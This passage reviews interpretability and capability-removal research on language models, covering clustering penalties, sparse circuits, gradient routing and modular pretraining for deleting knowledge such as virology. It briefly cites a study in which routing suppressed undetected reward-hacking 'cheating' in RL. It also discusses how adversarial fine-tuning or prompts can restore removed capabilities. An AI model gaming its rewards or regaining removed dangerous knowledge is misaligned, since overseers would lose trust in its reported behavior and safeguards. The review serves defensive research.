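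| Weights removed | Modularity gap | Circuit's share of all nodes | Circuit's share of surviving weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70% | 0.54 | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| 90% | 1.03 | 15.8% | 24.9% |

The weights had become much more modular, but the network's decisions had not become simpler. The pruned networks' circuits contained about three and nine times fewer weights than the original's, but pruning had removed weights everywhere. The circuits needed slightly more nodes than before, and different classes did not share fewer nodes.

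Effective circuit size is a count of weights, so it has the same weakness. A stricter test would check whether the circuits in Golechha and colleagues' networks also contain fewer neurons. Zhang also compares circuits only when they reproduce their own networks' decisions equally well, because a circuit that is allowed more mistakes can be smaller.

### Small circuits without clusters

Training with very few nonzero weights can produce small circuits without any clustering penalty. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a November 2025 OpenAI study by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually during the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also set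 about three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the model.

They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they did the following:

1. Give every node an adjustable mask that either keeps it or freezes it at its average activation.
2. Train the masks to lower the task loss and the number of kept nodes together.
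3. Find the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss, and count the nonzero weights between its nodes.

At the same loss on ordinary text prediction, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 links. It uses two neurons to detect a quotation mark and its type, and one attention head to copy the type to the end of the string. Freezing the nodes in such circuits, while leaving the rest of the model intact, severely damaged performance on the circuits' tasks.

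Gao and colleagues count links, so part of the factor of 16 could have the same cause as in Zhang's pruned networks. A replication that counts nodes suggests this isn't the whole explanation. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) found that sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two language tasks. On a third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

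Drori's main finding is that pruning can produce circuits that don't reflect how the full model works. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got over 95% accuracy on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. In another test, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time on a type of sentence that the pruning data left out, but many of the pruned circuits almost always got it wrong because they used a shortcut that the full model doesn't rely on.

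Any search for the smallest sufficient set of weights carries this risk, including the one used to measure effective circuit size. One safeguard is to test the circuit another way. Zhang removed 70% of DeiT-III's weights without further training, then restored only those in one class's original circuit. Across classes, this reversed 93% of the total loss in accuracy, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. For example, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%, then returned to 92%. The circuits evidently contained the weights their classes depended on, even though they hadn't become smaller.

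### Sparsity or clustering?

A clustering penalty is also a sparsity penalty, but it differs from ordinary sparse training in which weights it pushes towards zero. With four clusters, these are the three quarters of a matrix's weights that connect different clusters. Gao and colleagues' results show that sparse training alone can produce small circuits. None of these studies shows that arranging the remaining weights in clusters makes circuits smaller.

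The two factors, 16 and 1.6, don't show that sparsity works ten times better, because OpenAI's models are sparse in nearly every matrix, while the CIFAR-10 penalty seems to cover only one small matrix, and the tasks and pruning methods also differ. A direct test would be to train a third classifier with a penalty on 3,072 randomly chosen positions in the 64 × 64 matrix. If its circuits shrank as much as the clustered network's, sparsity would explain the result.

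The timing of the sparsity may also matter. Zhang suggests that a network trained under a constraint can organize its computation around it, while later pruning only removes weights from a computation that is already organized. This would explain why Zhang's circuits didn't shrink and the others did, but Zhang presents it as a hypothesis and proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

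Even if sparsity is what shrinks the circuits, clusters have a clear practical advantage. A computer can process each cluster as a small dense matrix, and current hardware is best at dense matrix operations. It handles scattered nonzero weights much less efficiently. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

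### The cost in accuracy

Golechha and colleagues tested how clustered GPT-2 small could become by fine-tuning it with the penalty until C stopped rising or performance began to fall. They did this separately for the matrices leading into and out of each layer's MLP. The matrices leading in could reach a higher C than those leading out, except in the first layer.

These limits are hard to use. The search could end for two different reasons, and if it ended because C stopped rising, a stronger penalty might raise C further without harming the model. The limits also apply to one matrix at a time. If all 24 MLP matrices reached their limits together, small losses could add up, and a later layer might no longer be able to compensate for a change in an earlier one. When the researchers penalized the input matrices of all 12 layers at once, they plotted C against training loss, which doesn't show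 how well the model predicts new text.

The February 2025 version of the paper concluded that circuits became smaller "without a decrease in overall performance" on the models and tasks it covered. In the July version, Gemma, the largest model tested, did worse after clustering, but the text gives no figure for the drop in performance.

No full trade-off curve yet shows accuracy on new data at many penalty strengths, and Golechha and colleagues leave this to future work. Other experiments differ too much to provide one. Accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points when Filan and colleagues combined their eigenvalue penalty with pruning, and by 1.1 points on ImageNet-100 when Rossigneux and Haroun used the clusterability loss. SplitNet lost no accuracy on a wide network.

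Gao and colleagues plotted a similar curve for sparsity by training models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights and comparing circuit size with loss on text prediction. In a model of fixed width, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

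Dividing a matrix into four equal clusters leaves only a quarter of its weights usable, so some loss of accuracy could come from having a smaller network. A 128 × 128 matrix divided this way has 4,096 usable weights, as many as an undivided 64 × 64 matrix. Comparing clustered and ordinary networks with the same number of usable weights would show how much accuracy is lost to the clustering itself.

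### Linear regions

Golechha and colleagues also argue that clustering must make the functions a network can compute much simpler. Their first argument is about linear regions. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and the network's output is a linear function of its input as long as no neuron switches. The switching points therefore divide the input space into regions, with one linear function in each. A network with more regions can compute a more complicated function.

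A layer with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ on/off combinations of its neurons. For a layer divided into clusters, Golechha and colleagues add up the combinations within each cluster. With 64 neurons in four clusters of 16, this reduces the maximum from 2⁶⁴ to 4 × 2¹⁶, or 2¹⁸.

The clusters' state counts should be multiplied, not added, because any state of one cluster can occur with any state of another. For example, two independent switches with three positions each have 3 × 3 = 9 joint positions. Four clusters with 2¹⁶ states each have (2¹⁶)⁴ = 2⁶⁴ joint states, the same as before.

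In a layer with two inputs and four neurons, each neuron switches along a straight line in the plane of inputs. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) counts the regions by adding one line at a time. A new line that crosses all m existing lines at different points is cut into m + 1 pieces, and each piece splits a region in two. The number of regions therefore grows from 1 to 2, 4, 7 and 11.

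Now divide the layer into two blocks, each with one input and two neurons. Neurons that read only x₁ switch along vertical lines, and neurons that read only x₂ switch along horizontal lines. Suppose they compute

max(0, x₁), max(0, x₁ − 1), max(0, x₂) and max(0, x₂ − 1).

The lines form a grid with 3 × 3 = 9 regions. If the network adds the four outputs, each region has a different linear function. Golechha and colleagues' method gives a maximum of 2² + 2² = 8, so this layer is a counterexample to their bound. Clustering reduces the maximum number of regions here only from 11 to 9.

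*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives the maximum for a full layer of any size. It equals the number of ways to choose a set of neurons no larger than the number of inputs. For two inputs and four neurons, this is 1 + 4 + 6 = 11. With two inputs, the effect of clustering grows with the number of neurons but never removes much more than half the regions:

| Neurons | Full layer | Two blocks |
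|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 9 |
| 8 | 37 | 25 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 2,601 |

With 64 inputs and 64 neurons, the formula counts every possible set of neurons, so a full layer has up to 2⁶⁴ regions. A layer in which each neuron takes a different input also reaches this maximum, and its matrix is block-diagonal for any number of clusters. Clustering therefore doesn't lower the maximum for the matrix that Golechha and colleagues penalized.

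A clustered layer can even have more regions than a full layer with the same number of parameters. The full layer in the example has 12 parameters (8 weights and 4 biases). Two blocks of three neurons also have 12 (6 weights and 6 biases) and give up to 4 × 4 = 16 regions.

The number of pieces an analyst has to examine is the sum of the clusters' interval counts. Three intervals of x₁ and three of x₂ form the grid of nine regions, so six descriptions are enough. This works only while the clusters stay separate. If a neuron in the next layer takes input from both clusters, the analyst may have to consider all nine combinations.

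Separate clusters lose the ability to combine their inputs. If one cluster reads only x₁, another reads only x₂, and the output adds their results, the network computes f(x₁) + g(x₂). For any such function, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The exclusive-or function, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, gives sums of 0 and 2, so no such network can compute it, however many regions it has. The limit disappears if each cluster receives all the inputs, as it can in Golechha and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier.

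### Nearly orthogonal directions

Their other argument concerns the number of features a layer can represent. A layer can hold more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in activation space. The directions can't all be at right angles, but if they nearly are, the features interfere only a little. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

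Golechha and colleagues put this number at eⁿ for a layer of n neurons. For a layer with clusters, they again add up the numbers for each cluster. If a layer of 64 neurons is split into four clusters of 16, the total falls from e⁶⁴, about 6 × 10²⁷, to 4e¹⁶, about 36 million.

These figures leave out an important factor. The cited theorem, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, guarantees room for e^(ε²n/8) directions, where ε is the tolerated error. If ε is 0.5, this is about 7 for the full layer and a total of about 7 for the four clusters. Both are well below the 64 exactly orthogonal directions the layer has, so the lemma is uninformative for a layer this small. It is informative for GPT-2 small's MLPs, which have 3,072 neurons. With the same ε, it guarantees about 5 × 10⁴¹ directions for the full layer and 10¹¹ for four separate clusters.

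But the smaller number applies only to features confined to a single cluster. For example, a layer of four neurons might have the clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If directions at least 60 degrees apart count as nearly orthogonal, and opposite directions count as one, then each cluster's plane has room for three nearly orthogonal directions, which makes six in total. The whole layer has room for twelve. Each of the twelve comes from choosing two neurons and giving them activations of either 1 and 1 or 1 and −1, before the ReLU. Eight of the twelve use a neuron from each cluster.

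A block-diagonal weight matrix still allows activation directions that span clusters. If every block is invertible, the matrix can produce any pattern of activations across the layer, given suitable inputs. A feature will spread across two clusters whenever the inputs to both carry information about it, as happens when those inputs contain redundant copies of the feature.

The number of usable features depends on how the next layer is connected. If the next matrix has the same clusters, each of its neurons receives input from only one cluster of the previous layer. It can then distinguish features only by their directions within that cluster, so the smaller number applies. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, the output layer receives input from all 64 neurons and can use directions that span clusters.

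Clustering matters for sparse autoencoders, which look for features by expressing a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions. Golechha and colleagues expect clustering to reduce their search space exponentially, but the computation would shrink much less. An autoencoder with m features for n neurons has weights in proportion to m × n. Four smaller autoencoders, each with a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, have a quarter as many weights in total. This reduction is useful, but an autoencoder trained on one cluster would capture only part of any feature that spreads across several.

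## Clustering without labels compared with routing chosen capabilities

Suppose a company wants to remove its language model's ability to help make a virus more dangerous but keep its ability to explain biology to students. A clustering penalty can separate the parts of a network, but it doesn't determine which part learns virology, or whether any single part does. In supervised routing, people decide before training which part of the network should learn virology, and they train that part on it.

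Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that training a model to refuse requests, or screening its answers, leaves the knowledge in the model. Unlearning methods try to erase knowledge after training, but according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), they fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training by someone who wants the capability back. Filtering a subject out of the training data is more reliable, but it requires a separate training run for every combination of capabilities a developer wants to offer.

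### How gradient routing works

The main supervised method comes from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). It has three steps:

1. Label the training examples that involve the unwanted capability.
2. Train on all the data, but let the labelled examples update only a chosen group of weights.
3. Delete those weights after training.

The second step changes backpropagation, which computes each weight's gradient by working backwards from the loss. At every link, gradient routing multiplies the backward signal by a number α that can differ from example to example. The signal is unchanged if α is 1 and blocked if α is 0. When it is blocked, the example doesn't contribute to the gradients of the weights behind that link, unless the signal reaches them by another path.

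For a layer's activations, the code replaces each activation with

mask × activation + (1 − mask) × fixed copy of the activation.

The two terms always add up to the original activation, so the whole network can still contribute to the prediction for a labelled example. But no gradient passes through the fixed copy, so the weights leading into the neuron don't change when the mask is 0.

For example, suppose a model should output 1 on a virology question, and its output is s + m, where s is a shared weight and m belongs to the chosen part. Both start at 0. Ordinary training raises them equally until each is 0.5, so deleting m leaves an output of 0.5. If every virology example is labelled, only m rises, until it reaches 1, and deleting it returns the output to 0.

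### The first experiments

Cloud and colleagues first tested routing on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. Theirs compressed each MNIST digit image into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other 16, then trained an extra decoder on each half to see what it contained. The decoder trained on the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same picture for every image of a digit from 0 to 4. The result barely varied across 20 runs. Separating the two groups is harder than it may seem, because an autoencoder trained on only one of them can reconstruct the other quite well.

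Routing can also give meaning to a single coordinate of a transformer's residual stream. In a model with 303 million parameters, the researchers routed learning about the word "California" to one coordinate in layers 6 to 18. The words most closely aligned with that coordinate afterwards included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed any of these.

Their largest removal test used a language model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. They repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on general web text, then tried to restore the capability with 20 steps on two virology examples. The table gives the increase in loss compared with the model before deletion.

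| Test text | After deletion | After repair and attempted relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Virology-related text | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| The same text, ignoring the 20 routed tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Deletion alone hurt predictions on general text more than on virology. The removal became selective only after the repair, when the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token was about 17% lower on virology and 3% lower on general text (last column). Without a filtered model for comparison, it is hard to tell how much virology knowledge remained in the model, though Cloud and colleagues call the results striking. The second row is more persuasive because it shows that routing 20 tokens affected predictions of many others.

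### Testing whether the capability is gone

A model can perform badly on a subject and still relearn it quickly, so fine-tuning is an important test. Cloud and colleagues used it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, from which they tried to remove stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When every such story was labelled, filtering resisted relearning best. Routing did no better than an unlearning method called RMU once the researchers corrected for the general damage it caused.

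*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a later version, selective gradient masking, which did much better. It blocks updates to the weights directly, whereas the earlier method masked activations, which still allowed labelled examples to change the weights leading out of the masked neurons. The new method also switches off the chosen part of the network on some ordinary examples, so that the rest learns to work without it.

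The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The chosen part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They then fine-tuned the model on text that was half biology until it was as good at biology as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens needed |
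|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens labelled as biology, so relearning the subject took roughly two thirds as much text as learning it originally. Part of this resistance may come from the model being slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that were equally good on general text, its later relearning matched that of the model trained without biology articles. It is therefore about as resistant to relearning as a filtered model, and much more resistant than a model treated with RMU.

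*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended routing to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every MLP layer, next to a large core that is always active. A virology batch passes through both the core and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the core works well with or without it.

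The compute ratio measures a model's performance as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means the model's loss matches that of the fully trained ordinary model. The table shows results for 26-million-parameter models trained on children's stories, with four of the 48 story topics as removable subjects.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
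|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A ratio of 0.77 on removed topics is reasonable compared with filtering, since even a model that has never read a story about aliens can predict most of the words in one from the language it learned in other stories. GRAM comes close to filtering in every column, while fine-tuning almost completely reverses MaxEnt.

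LoRA here means training a general model without the removable subjects, then adding a small set of weights for each one. In a more realistic test with 800 million parameters, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. LoRA did about as well as GRAM, and both came close to filtering. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping a subject's weights apart, whether or not routing is what separates them. GRAM did have an advantage when several modules were active together. With all four on, its performance on virology stayed the same, even though it had never trained that way, while LoRA's got worse. A single GRAM model can therefore serve all 16 combinations of the four subjects.

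Roland and colleagues repeated the test at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew, and GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. But in a separate summary, they warn that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. That absolute level matters more than the ratio to someone worried about misuse.

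### Examples that nobody labelled

With perfect labels, few methods would remove a dangerous capability better than filtering the training data. In practice, the classifier always misses some dangerous text, and a model trained on the filtered data learns from that text normally. Routing can limit the effect of the missed text.

In the example with the weights s and m, suppose only half the virology examples are labelled. The labelled half raises m alone, and the other half raises both weights equally. By the time s + m reaches 1, m has received twice as many updates as s, so m is 2/3 and s is 1/3. Deleting m leaves a third of the answer. Filtering would discard the labelled half, but with enough training, the unlabelled half would still raise s to 1. If the labelled examples came first, m would already give the right answer by the time the unlabelled ones arrived, so they would not change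 s.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It works only if the chosen part is active on unlabelled examples too. DEMix, an older design, gives each kind of text its own MLP and uses only one at a time, so unlabelled forest stories trained the MLP for ordinary stories. Unless every forest story was labelled, deleting the forest MLP didn't raise the loss on forest stories. With incomplete labels, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than DEMix, RMU or filtering did, but it also did more harm to performance on other stories as the amount of routed text grew.

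Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge from unlabelled text remains after deletion. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 0.7%, whereas filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower in larger models. Even without masking, unlabelled Spanish produced much larger relative updates in the chosen weights than English did, which supports the absorption explanation.

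English and Spanish share few words, so this is an easy case. Roland and colleagues also tested the four realistic subjects with labels on only half the data, using models of about 400 million parameters. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99. However, the missing labels were unrelated to the text's content. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual examples, which may also be the ones a module is least likely to absorb. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

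Some evidence on errors of this kind is encouraging. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied routing to reinforcement learning in models of up to 8 billion parameters, with a fine-tuning test at 32 billion. Routing largely prevented even forms of cheating that the detector could not recognize.

### Knowledge that subjects share

A virology paper also teaches grammar, statistics and ordinary biology. If labelled text never updates the core, the core loses these lessons. If it always does, the core learns virology as well. Roland and colleagues varied the probability of updating the core on labelled text, in their experiment with children's stories:

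| Chance of updating the core | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Better performance on the remaining capabilities comes with weaker removal of the targeted ones. The main experiments used probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. In the realistic test, the core therefore learned directly from about half of the dangerous text, but deleting the modules still worked nearly as well as filtering out that text.

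Shilov and colleagues' model had the same general performance as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation, a moderate loss. Training with GRAM takes as much computation as training one ordinary model, whereas filtering needed five training runs for the five combinations in Roland and colleagues' comparison.

Some capabilities may be too entangled with others to separate by any method. Cloud and colleagues note that much of what someone needs to build a biological weapon is ordinary biological knowledge. Removing it would make the model worse at legitimate biology, and a clustering penalty would face the same problem. Users could also supply missing knowledge in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be as vulnerable to this as models trained on filtered data.

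Tests of removal should also cover the data that remains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes experiments in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data made a model memorize more of the personal information that was left.

### Separating sources without a list of hazards

Gradient routing requires someone to name the dangerous subject before training. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) avoid this by giving each source of text its own neurons, so developers can decide later which sources to remove. This method still requires knowing which source each document came from.

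Their main model has a billion parameters and treats each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a source. Every MLP layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determines a pseudo-random set of 100 neurons from the pool, and these are the only pool neurons active for that article. On average, two articles have 1.25 of these neurons in common.

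The training data has no labels for which facts are specific to an article. If a fact appears in only one article, updates from other articles interfere with learning it in the shared neurons. Each pool neuron is active for only about 1 article in 80, so it gets much less interference and learns the fact first. After that, little error is left for the shared neurons to learn from. Facts that appear in many articles accumulate in the shared neurons instead.

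Ghosal and colleagues remove an article by switching from its set of neurons to that of the most similar article. They then compared the model's probabilities for correct answers and plausible wrong ones. Facts unique to the article largely disappeared, while facts found in several articles survived, as they did in a model retrained without the article. Two other unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. On four general benchmarks, the model averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary transformer.

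In a second experiment, the researchers sorted web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning and added the Harry Potter books as another source. With the books' neurons turned off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as one that had never seen them. Fine-tuning reversed the effect of an unlearning method within 10 steps. The experiment shows that automatically formed sources can coexist with a removable one, but not that automatic clustering would isolate a hazard, because the researchers had separated the books by hand.

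Keeping facts that several sources share works well for copyright claims, where an author wants a single book removed, but it is a weakness for dangerous knowledge. If ten sources describe the same hazardous procedure, the procedure may end up in the shared neurons and remain there after one source is removed. Ghosal and colleagues also leave open how to handle requests that don't match a source defined before training.

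### The case for each approach

| | Clustering penalty | Gradient routing | Separate neurons for each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must know in advance | Usually the number of clusters | The capability, with labelled examples | The source of each document |
| Where the capability ends up | Unknown until someone tests the clusters | Mostly in the chosen part | In the source's neurons, if few other sources contain it |
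| Unlabelled or shared knowledge | Could be in any cluster | Partly in the chosen part, partly in the rest | Shared facts stay in the shared neurons |
| Cost to other abilities | From no measurable loss to several points of accuracy | Small in recent versions | None measurable on four benchmarks |
| Tests of removal | Switching off clusters | Deletion, relearning and comparison with filtering | Comparison with retraining, hostile prompts and relearning |

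Label-free clustering is most attractive when developers don't know what to look for, because they can't label examples of a capability they haven't thought of. A new hazard may also become apparent only after training. If a model's clusters had different functions, researchers could examine them one by one and perhaps find an ability that nobody had named. They could then delete it, even if nobody had planned for its removal before training. Because the penalty acts on weights, it can also limit interactions between parts on every input, including unusual ones that no labelled dataset contains.

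So far this is mostly a hope. Clusters are often no more specialized than arbitrary groups of neurons, and the clustering studies described earlier didn't test whether a deleted ability was hard to relearn. Deleting a cluster could remove parts of several useful abilities while leaving copies of the dangerous one elsewhere. Rossigneux and Haroun's label-free routing produces modules for related classes, but nobody can choose in advance which classes share a module.

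For a hazard that people can already name, the evidence clearly favours supervised routing. Engineers know which weights to delete, and the best versions remove about as much of the hazardous capability as filtering the training data does. Supervised routing doesn't need a complete set of labels, since the chosen part of the network absorbs some of the unlabelled examples. The main limitations are that nearly all the tests measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can carry out dangerous tasks, and that the effects of later instruction training are unknown. Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

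### Combining routing with a clustering penalty

Routing determines which weights learn from which examples, but it doesn't constrain the links between the chosen part and the rest of the network. A clustering penalty could weaken those links while routing determined what each cluster learned. Golechha and colleagues discuss gradient routing as a way to assign each part's task by hand, but don't combine it with their clustering loss.

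Penalizing all cross-cluster weights would probably be a mistake. A virology module depends on the core's ability to process English, so weights from the core to the module are useful. Weights from the module to the core are the problem, because they let the core depend on the part that engineers plan to delete. In a fully connected network with no weights from the module's neurons to the core's, deleting the module would remove its direct contribution to the output but leave every core activation unchanged. The clusterability score C doesn't distinguish between the two directions, so it would need changing.

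Transformers would be harder to separate into modules, because the model would have to reserve some residual stream coordinates for each module, and normalization would still link those coordinates to the core. The penalty also couldn't replace routing, because a core with no links to the module could still learn virology from unlabelled text.

No published experiment appears to have combined routing with a penalty on weights between clusters. The closest is Cloud and colleagues' autoencoder, which combined routing with an L1 penalty on the 32 numbers in its encoding. That penalty encourages the autoencoder to represent each digit with few of those numbers, but it applies equally to both halves of the encoding and does not cover the weights between groups of neurons.

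*Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) connects the two ideas mathematically. It groups training examples whose gradients point in similar directions and assigns each group to an expert, which is a separate part of the network. Under idealized conditions, a single objective covers both ordinary clustering and spectral partitioning of the examples. These groups could replace human labels in a combined method. But they are clusters of data rather than neurons, so the combined method would still need a separate penalty to limit the weights between experts.

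A direct trial would compare an ordinary model, one trained with only the penalty, one with only routing, and one with both. Researchers would need to match the models on general performance before comparing how much of the deleted subject each lost and how quickly it came back. They should also measure general performance immediately after deletion, before any repair, because a one-sided penalty should help most at that point, which is also when Cloud and colleagues' virology model did worst.
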